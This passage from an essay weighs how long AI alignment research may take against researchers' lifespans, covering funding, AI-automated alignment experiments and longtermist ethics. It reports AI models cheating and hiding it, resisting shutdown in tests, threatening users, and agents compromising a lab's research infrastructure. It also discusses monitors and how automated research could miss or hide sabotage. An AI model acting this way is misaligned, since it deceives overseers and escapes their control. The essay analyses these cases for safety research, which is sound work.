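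This is the best argument for premise 1, and it leads almost directly to premise 4. If progress has to wait for new generations of researchers, many of today's researchers will be old or dead by the time the work is done. But Soares does not predict such a wait. He expected AGI too soon for alignment research to have decades, and said he expects more time only in scenarios where things go well.

Several commenters thought Soares had generalised from the wrong examples. One wrote that they all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when more people work on it, as it did during wars. Someone defending Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, large numbers of engineers could help. That would make alignment a mixed project like the one with the chain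 of five steps, but nobody knows how long the chain would be.

Another commenter found the argument convincing only if success requires a complete theory of alignment. If practical methods are good enough to align the next generation of AI, and those systems can do some of the research on aligning the generation after, researchers never need the whole theory at once. A third objection was that prioritising serial work assumes people can recognise it. If they can learn which theoretical questions matter only by running many experiments on real models, those experiments, which can be done in parallel, come first.

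One commenter asked Soares for numbers and suggested that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth half a percent to one percent of the future. The reply was that this time will probably be negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand it. The two disagree about how AI will develop, and a better estimate of serial time would not settle that.

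Hiring and planning also cause delays. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, notes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organisations need time for both, so money they receive today is worth more than the same money in two years. Some experienced researchers say that hiring quickly can slow a field down, because newcomers need mentors and tend to work on whatever is easy to measure, and because a large community discourages odd ideas. Others argue that there are only a handful of research directions because so few people have looked for more.

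### From a discovery to its use

An alignment solution protects nobody until AI developers adopt it, and in other fields adoption can take a long time. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) examined 32 treatments that highly cited studies had reported to be effective. The median time from a treatment's first description to its highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

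That sample includes only discoveries that succeeded. *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), an earlier study by members of the same group, followed 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that promised a new treatment or method of prevention. About twenty years later, five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of those widely. A scientist who hoped to see a discovery in use was more likely to be disappointed because it was never used than because it took too long.

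The most often quoted estimate of how long medical research takes to reach practice is 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 studies in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* and found that the results are hard to compare because researchers had measured the delay between different start and end points.

*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) used 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles from across science to count how many citations separate an article from the nearest patent. Of the articles cited at least once, 80 percent eventually led to a patent, typically two to four citations away. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents. The paper measured distance in citations rather than years, but each link takes time, so theoretical work usually takes longer than engineering to lead to a patent.

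These delays probably overstate the wait for practical alignment techniques. A new drug needs years of trials on patients, while an AI company can try a new training method on its next model, and the people who invent the method often work there. Medical delays are a better guide for abstract theory, which other researchers would first have to turn into methods. But even the medical delay does not make premise 4 true for young researchers, since more than nine in ten 30-year-olds will live another 24 years.

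### Halts with no end date

Proposals to stop AI development until researchers understand alignment would require the longest waits. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no fixed end date that prohibits building superintelligence. They see no reason in principle why people could not eventually build an aligned superintelligence, but they regard current methods of building AI as a dead end for that purpose and recommend abandoning them.

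Alignment researchers would still have work to do during a halt. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in its early days, or why later models have cheated and hidden it, or resisted being shut down in tests. They think existing models already hold "enough information to occupy researchers for decades". Developers once said they had to build AI to study alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI built so far is enough for that purpose.

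An open-ended treaty could be short, since it could end whenever governments were satisfied. Its length depends on the conditions they set, and some likely ones, such as the years-long record of success that Scher and colleagues suggest, take time that more money can't shorten. If the research takes 25 years, as in Soares's example, and governments then want ten years of good results, the halt would end in 2061. A researcher who is 30 now would have about an 85 percent chance of being alive then, and one who is 45 would have about a 60 percent chance.

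Some supporters of delay would wait even longer. A commenter on Soares's post argued that alignment may need people more intelligent than any now living, and that highly enhanced adults could exist in about 30 years with proper funding. Extra money could not shorten that much, because the enhanced children would still need time to grow up. If the 25 years of research began only then, the halt would last until 2091, and someone who is 30 today would have roughly a 10 percent chance of living to see it end. Premise 4 would then be true of nearly everyone now in the field, but only if the problem is very hard and a treaty holds for 65 years.

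### Which spending is on the scale of trillions

Premise 2 is that making AI safe will cost trillions of dollars. Nobody is spending close to that now. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures are commitments rather than annual spending, since some of the grants last several years. One of them gives Redwood Research over $70 million across two years. The largest grant so far, $160 million, will start Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

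Other donors are smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, implies about $350 million this year through Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and up to $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans $20 to $40 million, and Lightcone Commons has about $20 million for its first round. With Coefficient Giving, the total is roughly $1.5 billion, but this counts some grants twice and includes some money for other causes, such as animal welfare.

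It also leaves out a lot of funding. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised at least $1 billion over a year. But its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists AI resilience, the foundation's name for safety and related work, as only one of several areas, alongside curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, governments overtook philanthropists as funders of the field around 2023. AI companies also pay their own safety researchers. Even if these sources brought the total to ten times what the philanthropists give, it would be $15 billion.

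The number of people is small too. In September 2025 about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety at organisations known for it, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The count misses researchers who do safety work without calling it that, and some of the entries are doubtful. It lists 10 people at a research centre at Berkeley, where a member of staff would say 18, and 25 at one at Cambridge, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks of advanced AI. The true number could easily be two or three times as high.

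The field may currently be shorter of grantmakers than of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but there are too few people to decide where it should go. A new grantmaker would probably handle more than $30 million in the first year. One commenter was unconvinced and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million immediately.

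Trillions of dollars are going into building AI. After the first quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion during the year. By 30 October, their plans came to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to the technology investor Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Fitzgerald puts their capital spending over their whole history at more than $2 trillion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon, for instance, also builds warehouses, but most of the recent money has gone on chips and data centres. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

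| Spending | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2025 | $0.35 billion |
| Main philanthropic funders of AI safety, 2026 | about $1.5 billion |
| The whole Apollo programme, in today's money | about $200 billion |
| Capital spending planned by four technology companies, 2026 | $720 to $740 billion |
| Possible capital spending by the largest data-centre companies, 2027 | up to $1,163 billion |

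The four companies plan to invest nearly 500 times as much in 2026 as the main philanthropic funders plan to give.

The whole job could still be expensive, even though today's budgets are small. If a person-year of alignment research costs $300,000, including computers and offices, and the work is 10 to 20 percent done, the rest will cost $12 to $27 billion. Computing could raise the cost of a person-year to $1 million, which would bring the remaining total to $40 to $90 billion. Only an effort the size of Apollo, at $1 trillion to $3.5 trillion, would reach the figure in premise 2. (The real Apollo was much cheaper because a person-year cost only about $60,000 in today's money.) So the premise could be true, but only at the hard end of the range. Spread over the 31 years such an effort would take, $3.5 trillion averages about $110 billion a year, less than a sixth of what the four companies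 plan to invest in 2026.

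## Whether AI systems can shorten the research

Estimates of how long alignment will take are in years of human work, but AI companies expect AI to do much of it. In 2023 OpenAI had a team whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who co-led the team, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he does not think anyone is ready to align AI that is smarter than people. He hopes for a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust to do it, which he considers a much easier goal.

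If this works, alignment could need decades of human effort without taking decades of calendar time, and premise 1 would no longer lead to premise 4.

### The arithmetic of a speed-up

AI could shorten research in two ways. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which helps with work that can be divided among many people. A model can also read, write and reason faster than a person, which helps even when each step depends on the one before. A million copies thinking at human speed would still take 25 years to finish one of Soares's 25-year pieces of serial work, while a single copy thinking ten times as fast would take two and a half years.

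That is only true if the work consists entirely of thinking. If researchers have to wait for a long experiment, for computing power or for a person to check a result, faster thinking does not shorten the wait.

Suppose a project would take people 30 years, and AI speeds up 80 percent of it tenfold and the other 20 percent not at all. The first part shrinks from 24 years to 2.4, the second still takes six, and the project takes 8.4 years. In general, if people alone would need T years and AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the new total is

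T × (f/s + 1 − f)

For a 30-year project the results are:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 8.4 years | 6.2 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |

However fast AI becomes, the research will take at least as long as the part AI doesn't speed up. If AI speeds up 80 percent of the work, raising the speedup from ten times to a hundred saves about two years, while finding a way to speed up another tenth of the work saves nearly three.

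The speed-up matters most to older researchers. If people do the 30-year project without AI, they finish in 2056, when a researcher who is 60 today has less than a one in three chance of being alive. If nobody starts until suitable AI arrives in 2031, the project ends in 2039, and her chance of being alive then is 83 percent. For a researcher who is 30 today, the chance rises only from 89 to 97 percent.

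### Problems that come with a score

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into running experiments about alignment, doing conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular AI system more aligned. He thinks current AI is best suited to experiments. Researchers usually design their own benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models, but he counts this design work as conceptual because it is much harder to automate.

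Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest test of AI on alignment experiments, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals). For each fault, they picked a small open model and three to five benchmarks. Five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to raise the model's scores.

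The agents began with four other agents' survey of earlier research. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw the score. A monitoring program blocked methods that used the test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model started at 40 percent on a benchmark and reached 70, the method had closed half the gap. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

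For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average proposed methods for seven of the faults. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing their scores, while the agents could keep revising theirs. The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities, but someone who could see the scores might well have fixed that.

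Another experiment tested whether a weaker model can help align a stronger one, which the companies' plan depends on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. This closed 65 percent of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

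These experiments were fast because the training runs were short. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to show up only when an AI system works on a task for days. If every trial took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods, however fast they thought. There may also be no benchmark for a new fault. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can measure common failures.

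### Questions that come without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to chips for experiments.

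The papers' original authors gave one agent's results 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had managed all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

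But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

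Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias probably does not explain the result, because the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in about fifteen rounds of revision.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI needs human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 sets of agents from a researcher's idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the first group did no better. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal part in AI research projects, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* were creating benchmarks, while in Chen and colleagues' study people had already chosen them. Human ideas may matter less once somebody has decided what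 counts as success.

Figures from everyday work at OpenAI support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such numbers, which do not mean that research goes three or four times as fast. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, as the formula above implies.

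None of this shows what share of alignment research AI could speed up. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Much of the slow part of research will become fast if an AI system learns to judge which results are worth having. Otherwise, the total research time will stay close to the time people need for that judgement, even if everything else becomes instant.

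### How much people have to check

AI could also finish the research quickly but get it wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything.

They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in predictable ways. One such task is deciding how much a test on a small, safe model reveals about a much more capable one. Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones that people overlook. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.

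A set of studies by the same AI can also seem more convincing than it is. Suppose ten studies each have a one in five chance of failing to detect that a new model is secretly working against its developers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a one in ten chance of being false, and they all fail when the assumption is false, that chance is at least one in ten.

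In most sciences later work exposes errors like these, but in alignment they might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent case in which Anthropic's automated evaluations found no severe misalignment in one version of a model, although that version was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

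AI might help people check AI. For example, two systems could debate a claim until a person has only one small point to settle. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of method promising but unfinished, partly because nobody knows how to combine many small judgements whose errors are linked. Until somebody does, checking will remain a slow part of the work, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut it short.

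### Which research speeds up first

AI will also speed up research that makes AI more capable. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. In its example of the danger, capabilities research reaches that speed in 2030 and alignment research in 2032. In those two years, capabilities would make as much progress as in 20 years at today's pace, while alignment would make little more than two years' worth.

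The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with higher numbers for work that AI could speed up more easily. The weighted averages were 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. Capabilities researchers can usually see at once whether a change has improved a score, and they rely more on engineering than on new insights. Theoretical alignment research had the lowest average of the ten areas, at 4.04.

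The gap depends heavily on how the model weights two factors. Clear feedback strongly favours capabilities research, but that research also depends more on computing power, which extra AI workers cannot supply. The model weights the two factors equally, and doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap from 1.24 points to about 0.14. The author spent roughly a week on the forecast, took some of the ratings from AI models and asks readers not to rely heavily on the conclusion.

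A commenter also expected capabilities research to lose some of its advantage. Once AI can do most week-long tasks, each test of whether a new version is better may take a week or more, whereas many safety questions can be tested quickly. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite, because they think the dangerous faults will be the ones that take longer to find. Who is right depends on whether short tests can reveal how an AI system behaves over long tasks.

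OpenAI does not assume that alignment will keep up. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, in the week the company published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dangers of faster progress and called on companies to slow down voluntarily. The forecast suggests giving safety researchers the first month with each new model and turning more safety problems into ones with a measurable score.

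### Unfinished research as a guide for AI

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that work people could not finish for decades is still worth doing, even if AI will soon do research. A line of research, even a hopelessly incomplete one, gives future AI systems something specific to continue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The better people understand a problem, the better they can direct AI towards a solution. He has in mind fields such as agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and decisions are, which has few uses today.

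His argument fits the arithmetic of the 30-year project. If people did five of its six slow years before capable AI arrived, one slow year and 2.4 fast ones would remain, and the project would end 3.4 years after the AI arrived instead of 8.4. This assumes that people can do the slow part first and that they choose the right slow part.

Nikola Jurkovic commented on Nesov's post that somebody has to tell the AI to continue the research. He argued that if the heads of AI companies do not respect an idea, their AI systems will probably never work on it, so researchers should make their work credible to those companies. John Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one company to keep selling access to models nearly as good as its best, which would let outside researchers pursue whatever they liked.

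Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI could do research. OpenAI's figures partly support this. Its median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outsiders pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each use at least $1.75 million over the same period. Independent researchers could use the same models, but few could afford to use them as much.

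Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought that short timelines probably cut the value of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. Theoretical work takes time away from work on the systems people are about to build, and if the theory is wrong, handing it to AI could entrench the mistake. He also suspected motivated reasoning, because people who enjoy theoretical work can use the argument to justify continuing it. A convenient argument can still be correct, but the suspicion is a good reason to ask for evidence from people who have nothing to gain if the argument is accepted.

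Chen and colleagues' experiments provide a little mixed evidence. Starting from a researcher's idea did not help their agents, which counts against Nesov. But when the agents worked on sycophancy, they closed 29.4 percent of the gap with a survey of earlier research and 20.7 percent without it. That comparison rests on one run of each kind, so the difference could be luck. If it is real, earlier human research helped the agents. Neither result is much evidence about fields where nobody can measure success, which are the fields Nesov most wants to defend.

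### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would leave most of the work until later. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people will know more about advanced AI once they can see how it works and how the economy uses it. He thinks people should build a field only shortly before they need it, and that it would have been absurd to ask someone in the year 1000 to build one for preventing nuclear war.

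Hanson returned to the subject in 2022, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He wrote that engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying the details of real machines, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At 5 percent a year, for instance, $1 million grows to $4.3 million in 30 years.

He accepts that waiting would be a mistake if AI could become overwhelmingly powerful all at once. If such a leap were equally likely in any year and people expected it in about 200 years, it would have a half percent chance of happening next year, which he thinks could justify acting now. But he considers a leap unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he thinks people would see gradual progress coming.

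Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, traced much of his disagreement with AI safety researchers to his belief that human-level AI was at least a century away. But if AGI arrives around 2050, the median year among the experts who expect it this century, his own rule implies that the time to build a field is now or very soon.

Others doubt that seeing a problem makes it easy to solve. According to *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, AI could improve gradually over a decade or two while its accidents got worse every year. People would have plenty of ideas for preventing the accidents, but each idea might fail or make the AI less useful. Gradual progress gives people a warning, but they may still need years of earlier research to act on it.

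Much of what Hanson wanted to wait for has also arrived. In 2022 he wrote that no machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That is far from a coup, but it gives researchers real failures to study. His argument therefore no longer counts against most alignment research, though it still counts against abstract theory about systems that do not exist yet, which Nesov defends.

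Cheap AI labour strengthens Hanson's point about money for some kinds of work. There is little reason to pay a person $150 an hour for engineering that an agent may soon do for $4, and Jurkovic also advises researchers to put off projects that need a lot of engineering. But waiting does not make the slow work cheaper. If people can do that work in advance, each year of it they leave undone will add a year to the wait after capable AI arrives.

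## Whether a benefit after one's death is a reason to work

If alignment takes decades even with help from AI, a researcher may die before superintelligence arrives safely. Longtermists reject the moral half of premise 5, that people should not work for benefits they will not live to see.

### The longtermist argument

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* rests on three claims: future people matter morally, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can affect how their lives go. The first is a familiar idea. For example, a builder who uses weak concrete in a school should care about the children it may crush in thirty years, even though none of them has been born yet.

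Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, turn these claims into a calculation. They start with the best well-tested way of helping people soon, which is to hand out bednets against malaria. This saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume a 0.1 percent chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Multiplying that by the expected number of future people gives the number of lives that the spending is worth:

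| Estimate | Expected future people | Value of $100 spent on AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 10^24 | 1 trillion lives |
| Low | 10^18 | 1 million lives |
| Restricted | 10^14 | 100 lives |

The restricted estimate of 10^14 future people assumes that ten billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years and that nobody ever settles space. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10^16 as a typical lower-end figure. But even with 10^14 people, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets.

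Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard evidence for the 0.1 and 1 percent. The 0.1 percent is cautious, since many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. The 1 percent may be out of date. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it, a small fraction of what it commits now. If funders choose the best projects first, another $100 achieves less today than it did then.

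The researcher's own death has almost no effect on this sum. Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything from about 100 years after the decision, when hardly anyone now old enough to choose a career will be alive, so practically all the benefits they add up would come after her death. She is one person among at least 10^14, and her death matters to the total mainly because it limits how many years she can work. They apply the same reasoning to a graduate who can train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and conclude that safety research is the better choice in expectation.

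A better outcome does not always create a duty to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it does when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the action breaks no serious moral rule. They think most people in rich countries who are choosing between careers that help others are in that position. Someone who would have to give up a great deal could accept the calculation and still deny having a duty.

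### Discounting future lives

The calculation gives a life in the year 3000 the same weight as a life today. Economists usually discount future benefits, often by several percent a year when they assess climate policy. Some of their reasons apply only to money, which can earn interest. The two possible reasons for discounting lives are pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, and the risk that the benefit never comes.

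At a yearly rate d, a life saved in t years counts for 1/(1 + d)^t of a life saved today:

| Rate | One life in 100 years | One life in 500 years | Lives in 500 years that equal one today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.0069 | 145 |
| 3% | 0.052 | 0.0000004 | 2.6 million |

If the 3 percent is pure time preference, someone in 1526 should have saved one neighbour rather than two million people alive in 2026. Most moral philosophers find this absurd and set the rate at zero. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38 percent of economists who specialise in discounting agreed with a zero rate.

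They describe a zero discount rate as nearly essential to their argument. If ten billion people live in each century, about 100 million are born each year. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, all those future births together count for only 100 million/0.01, or ten billion lives, instead of 10^14. Spending $1 billion to lower the risk by one in 100,000 would then save the equivalent of 100,000 lives. That is 0.01 lives per $100, fewer than bednets save for the same money.

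Pure time preference therefore defeats strong longtermism, but it does little to support premise 5. It discounts a benefit by its date, regardless of who is alive then. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a life saved in 2085 counts for 0.56 of a life saved now. A researcher aged 30 and one aged 60 should both use that figure, although only the younger has any real chance of being alive in 2085.

Discounting for risk is much less controversial. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of going extinct in each century, the chance that anyone will be around to benefit is 80 percent in 100 years and 33 percent in 500. That amounts to a discount of about 0.2 percent a year. A 1 percent rate, if justified purely by the risk of extinction, implies a 63 percent chance of extinction every century. Unlike pure time preference, this discount shrinks if safety research succeeds.

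Another, more personal kind of discounting favours one's own generation over distant ones. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has examined whether people may do this in the way they may favour relatives over strangers. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this might justify some extra weight for contemporaries, but doubt it would change their conclusion.

### Bostrom's comparison of delay and risk

If future lives count fully, delay is also a loss, because some people who could have lived never will. Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of that loss in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives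 a second.

Bostrom concludes from this that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose a civilisation could last a billion years once it had spread. A delay of one year would lose a billionth of its value, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore gain as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. In general, if the future could last T years, a delay of D years is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than D/T.

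A halt to AI development of 50 years would have to lower the risk by only 0.000005 percentage points. Even if humanity could last just a million years, 0.005 points would be enough. So if all possible people count, it hardly matters on this reasoning whether alignment takes ten years or a hundred, provided the extra time makes success more likely. (People now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes, whereas Bostrom's title refers to the cost of delay.)

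The ranking changes if only living people count. Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will survive long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He compares this loss with poverty and disease, and considers it terrible but not enough to outweigh every other cause.

He then supposes that new medicine might let some living people survive for an extremely long time. Extinction would be far worse for them because they would lose that chance, but they would also lose it if they died of old age a year before the medicine arrived. Someone who counts only living people therefore has to weigh deaths from an unsafe technology against deaths during the wait, and can no longer treat a delay of decades as negligible. Bostrom's 2026 model quantifies this tradeoff.

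### How long a reduction in risk lasts

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Greaves and MacAskill, objects to the arithmetic rather than the ethics. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) begins with a model from Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four times the value of one century, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer.

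If people halve this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent but leave later risks unchanged, they raise the chance of surviving the century by ten points. Surviving it is worth 5v (the century itself and the four expected after it), so they gain 0.5v. If the risk were 2 percent per century, surviving would be worth 50v, but halving this century's risk would raise the chance by only one point, so the gain would again be 0.5v. Removing this century's risk completely is worth v, however large the risk was. That is still ten billion lives, but far fewer than 10^14.

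This greatly lowers Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. With ten billion people and a 20 percent risk per century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. Lowering the risk by one in 100,000 is worth 500,000 lives per $1 billion, or 0.05 per $100. AI safety would be twice as cost-effective as bednets instead of 4,000 times.

Thorstad considers several ways of restoring the larger figure. One is to assume that the value of a century grows over time, which makes a small cut in risk worth more. Reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 0.1 centuries in the basic model, but about 60 centuries if value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction. The most promising is to suppose that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk drops to a very low level. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the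 risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the same reduction is worth 16 centuries. (He writes 160 in the text, but his table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries.

He doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Humanity may grow wiser or richer, but he finds no good reason to expect either to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but he does not believe a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence in control of Earth.

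Thorstad sets aside, in a footnote, the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils. That omission matters a great deal for AI safety research, because an aligned superintelligence might help people prevent pandemics and wars for as long as it existed. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a superintelligent system in power could stay there as long as civilisation lasts, since it can copy itself and does not age. If they are right, people who align the first such system also lower the risk in every later century. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, has since extended the model to let the duration of a risk reduction vary.

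A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that this will happen. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. That chance alone makes reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent worth 160 centuries of human life. Thorstad's calculation is a good reason to distrust figures like 10^24, but it makes AI safety roughly comparable to bednets only for someone who thinks a lasting fall in risk has almost no chance of happening.

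### Other dangers and smaller populations

Even if humanity were safe from AI, it could still die out in a pandemic. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much this background risk matters. An earlier estimate found that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would save a year of life for $18 to $50. When Thorstad adds a 20 percent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to at least $35,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

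Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20 percent risk per century, and researchers remove that half for good. The remaining risk is 10 percent, so the value of the future rises from four centuries to nine, a gain of five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The gain is no larger because something else would probably kill everyone within a thousand years or so. This again assumes that aligned AI would do nothing about the other dangers.

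Thorstad also thinks longtermists expect too many future people. MacAskill's book draws humanity as stick figures that each stand for ten billion people. About ten figures cover everyone who has lived so far, and five million more would cover the future if the population stayed at ten billion for another 500 million years. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if women settle at an average of 1.66 children each, only 20 to 30 billion more people, or two to three stick figures, will ever be born.

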